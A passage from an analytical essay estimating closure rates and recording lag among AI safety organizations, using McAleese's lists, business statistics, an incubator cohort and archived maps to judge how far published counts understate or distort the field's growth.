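The survivorship formula can also estimate how many organizations should have closed. Applied to each cohort in the technical table since 2010, it gives about 15 closures by September 2025 if the exit rate was 5%, and about 36 if it was 10%. The table has one closure from those cohorts, the NYU group. A dozen or so small groups could easily have closed unnoticed, since many of the active ones have only two or three people. It is harder to believe that nobody noticed 35 closures, which would be more than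 half the number of active organizations in the table.

### How often young organizations close

A rate of 1.1% also looks too low compared with business statistics. The European Union's enterprise death rate was 8.5% in 2023, nearly eight times as high. In the United States, roughly a fifth of new business establishments close within a year and about half within five, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Their closure rate averages about 14% a year and is highest in the first year.

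Sociologists call the higher death rate of new organizations the liability of newness, a term Arthur Stinchcombe introduced in 1965. He argued that people in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar roles, work with strangers and earn the trust of outsiders. AI safety groups should be especially vulnerable because so many are young. Of the 66 active organizations in the technical table, 52 began in 2021 or later.

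The technical table lists 23 organizations founded in 2021 and 2022. If that list were complete and they had closed at the rate of American businesses, eight or nine would have closed by September 2025. The table shows one closure among them. Either AI safety organizations last much longer than ordinary businesses, or most of those that closed are missing from the table.

AI safety organizations probably do close somewhat less often than ordinary businesses, and some of their closures are probably also missing from the records. Many businesses in the official figures are one-person firms that close when they lose their only customer, while a professor's group can last as long as the professor's job, and a government institute doesn't need to make a profit. But many AI safety nonprofits depend on a few funders, and one slow grant decision can be enough to close them, as happened to AI Safety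 Support in 2023.

Small nonprofits would be a closer comparison, but it is hard to tell when they close. A charity can stop working without dissolving. The IRS automatically revokes an American nonprofit's tax exemption only after three consecutive years without a required return, so anyone who dated closures by revocation would record them years late.

### Recording lag

The clearest example of recording lag is in Rice's *AI Watch*, a database of people's jobs in AI safety. It lists between 801 and 828 positions starting in each year from 2018 to 2021, but only 397 in 2022 and 2 in 2023.

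Rice last updated that copy on 21 May 2023, nearly five months into the year. At the 2021 pace, about 310 positions would have started by then. Hiring in AI safety did not fall to almost nothing in the months after ChatGPT's release, so the missing positions must be ones that nobody had recorded yet.

If as many positions started in 2022 as in 2021, the database had about half of the 2022 positions by May 2023. This estimate is rough because another 1,237 positions have no start date, and some may be recent. The lag also depended on what the site's funder paid for. Rice noted that this was mostly updates to organizations already in the database, which would make new ones especially slow to appear.

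McAleese's tables have a similar drop at the end, from 15 technical foundings in 2024 to 5 in 2025. One reader thought the curves were starting to look S-shaped, as they would if growth were leveling off. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data didn't yet include everything that would begin in 2025.

The missing months explain only part of the drop. Five foundings in eight and a half months is a pace of about seven a year, less than half the 2024 figure. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance would produce a drop at least this large about 10% of the time. Recording lag is a likely cause of the rest, because an organization founded in June may not have a website by September.

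McAleese's two lists give a rough way to correct for this. The 2025 table dates 14 technical organizations to 2022, and 7 of them were already on the list McAleese published in September 2022. If the 2025 table is equally incomplete for its own year, the 5 foundings it shows for 2025 would imply about 10 for the whole year. Epidemiologists correct recent case counts in a similar way, using the share of past cases that were reported late, but they usually have many weeks of reports, while this estimate uses one pair of lists.

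Some organizations also go unnoticed for much longer than a year. The 2022 list included 21 technical groups, but the 2025 table has 39 with founding dates of 2022 or earlier. Twenty of those 39 were not among the technical groups on the 2022 list, and 13 of the 20 had begun before 2022. Stanford's Center for AI Safety, for instance, has a founding date of 2018.

The reader who suspected that McAleese kept discovering people already in the field also concluded that, if past revisions were a guide, the current total was too low by 50–100%. McAleese pointed to the longer list and the new staffing model, but didn't say whether an undercount of that size was plausible.

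Counting organizations is a better test of the reader's idea because it doesn't depend on the staffing model. The count rose from 21 groups to 39, an increase of 86%, which is within the reader's range. However, nine of the added groups are each named after a single researcher, and McAleese may have become more willing to list such groups. Without those nine, the increase is 43%. If Gemini Deep Research made the 2025 search more thorough, the undercount could also be smaller that year than in 2022. The reader's range is best treated as a warning about the total.

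An undercount distorts the growth rate only if the missing share differs between old and new cohorts. If a list is missing a third of the organizations from every year, its totals are too low but its growth rate is correct.

Recording lag and closures both cause such differences. Suppose organizations go unnoticed for an average of one year, with a constant chance of discovery, and 10% close each year. A list of active organizations would then include 57% of the one-year-old cohort, 70% of the three-year-old cohort and 41% of the nine-year-old cohort. The 5 organizations from 2016 would still represent about 12 foundings, but the 15 from 2024 would represent about 26. The true rise would be about twofold, compared with threefold in the raw counts and 35% after correcting for closures alone. Correcting only for closures can therefore understate growth.

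### Following the 2022 list forward

A better way to estimate the exit rate is to take a dated list and find out what happened to each organization on it. Organizations that later close stay in the calculation because they are already on the list. McAleese's post is suitable because it is dated September 2022 and names each group.

Seventeen of its 21 technical groups were still active in the September 2025 table. The other four are FHI, the NYU group, MIRI and Encultured AI, a company with two researchers in 2022. McAleese's 2025 tables omit Encultured, so they give no closure date for it.

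Encultured may have moved into healthcare. A staff directory page, The Org's *Andrew Critch*, lists Critch as chief executive of Encultured since December 2021 and of another company, HealthcareAgents, since January 2024. But a directory entry can stay online long after a job has ended, so Encultured's status is unresolved.

The table below gives the three-year survival rate under four readings of this evidence. It uses mid-2024 for the NYU group and MIRI, and January 2024 for Encultured.

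| Endings counted | Survivors out of 21 | Survival over three years | Exit rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 20 | 95% | 1.6% |
| FHI and the NYU group | 19 | 90% | 3.3% |
| Those two and Encultured | 18 | 86% | 5.1% |
| Those three and MIRI's technical work | 17 | 81% | 7.0% |

The second and third rows are the most reasonable for a count of the whole field, since MIRI still works on AI safety. Their exit rates are three to five times the 1.1% from the 2025 table. These rates are very uncertain, because three closures among 21 organizations over three years are consistent with a true exit rate from about 1% to 15%.

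All 12 non-technical organizations in the 2022 post were still active in 2025. OpenAI and DeepMind are on both of the post's lists, so the lists cover 31 organizations in total. Three closures among the 31 would mean an exit rate of 3.4% a year, and two would mean 2.2%.

The AISafety.com map extends the follow-up to March 2026. It includes all 12 non-technical organizations and 14 of the 17 technical groups that were active in September 2025. The missing three are GoodAI, Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley and Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. The last two are professors' groups, which the map often leaves out, so their absence isn't good evidence that they closed.

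Company registers can help with cases like these, though they are more useful for confirming a closure than for ruling one out. A spring 2024 copy of Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)* lists Aligned AI, one of the 17, as active. A company can keep that status with no staff, as long as it files its paperwork. The page also shows when the next accounts and annual statement are due, and a missed deadline can be an early sign of trouble.

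The choice of starting list also affects the result. McAleese found the 2022 organizations by looking for groups that were already visible. These tend to be older and better funded, so their exit rate is probably lower than that of new groups. A reasonable estimate for established organizations is therefore 2–5%, which would lower McAleese's 24% to 18–22%.

This method needs a list with a known date. The undated *List of AI safety organizations* has 32 names, including FHI, Encultured, the NYU group and Ought. It must date from 2023 or later, because it includes Apollo Research and Timaeus, which began that year. The inclusion of FHI suggests that it was written before April 2024, but compilers often leave closed organizations on their lists. Twenty-five of the 32 are on the March 2026 map, but nobody can calculate an exit rate from that without knowing how much time passed between the two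 lists.

### Eleven organizations from one incubator

Tracking new organizations requires a list made before it was clear which would last. Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations, published such a list for its first incubation program, held in London in the winter of 2024–25. It names all eleven participating organizations, including some that had little more than a founder and a plan.

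Catalyze Impact's funding proposal, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, estimated a medium to high risk that a significant share of the incubated organizations would fail to have a big impact. Possible reasons included a poor match between founders, research plans that turned out not to be useful, and a lack of money. A later update on the same page describes what happened to some of the founders.

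| Organization | Planned work | Funding sought | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luthien | Tools for AI control | $500,000 | Nearly $190,000 in seed funding; on the March 2026 map |
| Wiser Human | Modeling threats and testing safeguards | $400,000 | $15,000 in donations |
| Lyra Research | Automating safety research | $100,000 | Founder co-founded Coordinal Research |
| A company in stealth | Automating alignment research | $400,000 | Founder co-founded Coordinal Research |
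| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for staff at AI companies | $264,000 for six months | A founder now works on a communications project |
| TamperSec | Tamper detection for AI hardware | Up to $2 million | Unresolved |
| Netholabs | Emulating brains | Not stated | Unresolved |
| More Light | Protecting insiders at AI companies | About $700,000 | Unresolved |
| Live Theory | New research methods | $100,000–500,000 | Unresolved |
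| Anchor Research | Testing AI agents over days or weeks | $50,000–200,000 | Unresolved |
| Aintelope | Safety mechanisms modeled on biology | 475,000, currency not stated | Unresolved |

Only Luthien and Wiser Human are known to have continued under their original names. The founders of Lyra Research and the stealth company now run one organization, Coordinal Research, which had raised $110,000 by the time of the update. At least one founder of the AI Leadership Collective stayed in the field with a different project. If continuing in a new organization counts as survival, at least five of the eleven teams (45%) survived, and possibly all eleven did.

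That range is too wide to give a useful exit rate, but it shows how quickly new organizations merge and change. Even if every team survived, the eleven organizations would become ten because two founders combined theirs.

The six unresolved cases could probably be settled in a few hours. According to Catalyze Impact, TamperSec and Netholabs were Delaware corporations, Netholabs also had a British subsidiary, and Aintelope had a legal entity in Germany, so all three should have register entries. Anchor Research had a fiscal sponsor, whose client list could be checked. For the others, emailing the founders might be quicker. Anyone compiling the dates would also need to decide whether Netholabs, which records brain activity in mice, does AI safety work.

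The cohort also shows how much McAleese's tables leave out. Seven months after the program ended, Luthien was the only one of the eleven in the technical table, and Coordinal Research was also missing. McAleese dates Luthien to 2024. Adding the other ten to 2024 would raise that year's technical foundings from 15 to 25, while adding them to 2025 instead would raise that year's from 5 to 15.

Adding incubated projects would create a new distortion, because nobody made an equally thorough list of people who were trying to start AI safety organizations in 2016. If a compiler includes every incubated project from 2024 but only the survivors from 2016, the increase in foundings partly reflects better records of short-lived attempts. To compare 2016 and 2024 fairly, the compiler could count only organizations that lasted at least two years.

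Incubated organizations may not close at the same rate as other new ones. Catalyze's participants had mentors, potential co-founders and access to seed funders, which should help them survive. But many joined before they had settled on a legal form or raised much money, when plans are most likely to change. The list of Catalyze's cohort would be most useful alongside similar lists from other incubators.

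### Old maps and the graveyard

Archived copies of the AISafety.com map could provide many more organizations to follow. The original map drew its entries from a spreadsheet that readers could correct, according to *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*. A 2023 copy of that spreadsheet would be a much larger starting list than McAleese's 21 technical groups.

Comparing copies also gives approximate closure dates. If an organization is on the map in one copy and gone from the next, the editors removed it between the two. *Bryce Robertson’s Shortform* gives a minimum schedule for maintaining AISafety.com's resources, with general sweeps every three months and broken-link checks every one to three months. Quarterly copies could therefore date most removals to within a few months.

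An organization may be removed from the map because it changed fields or no longer fits the map's criteria, so a removal doesn't always mean a closure. Some closures take years to show up, as Ought's did. A link check won't detect a closure if the organization's website stays online after the staff have left.

The map's graveyard of discontinued projects would help fill in the missing closures. A compiler could search it for organizations that were never in McAleese's tables, then look up when each one began and ended. The compiler would need to add each organization to the stock for the years it was active as well as count its closure, because adding only the closures would make the exit rate too high.

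The graveyard omits projects that its editors never heard of. Some groups close before they have a website, and a safety team inside a company can disband without an announcement. A project under a fiscal sponsor may leave only a line in a grant database. The best records of these attempts are probably applications to funders and incubators, including those from people who were turned down. A funder could publish how many of each year's applicants were still working on their project two years later, without naming them.
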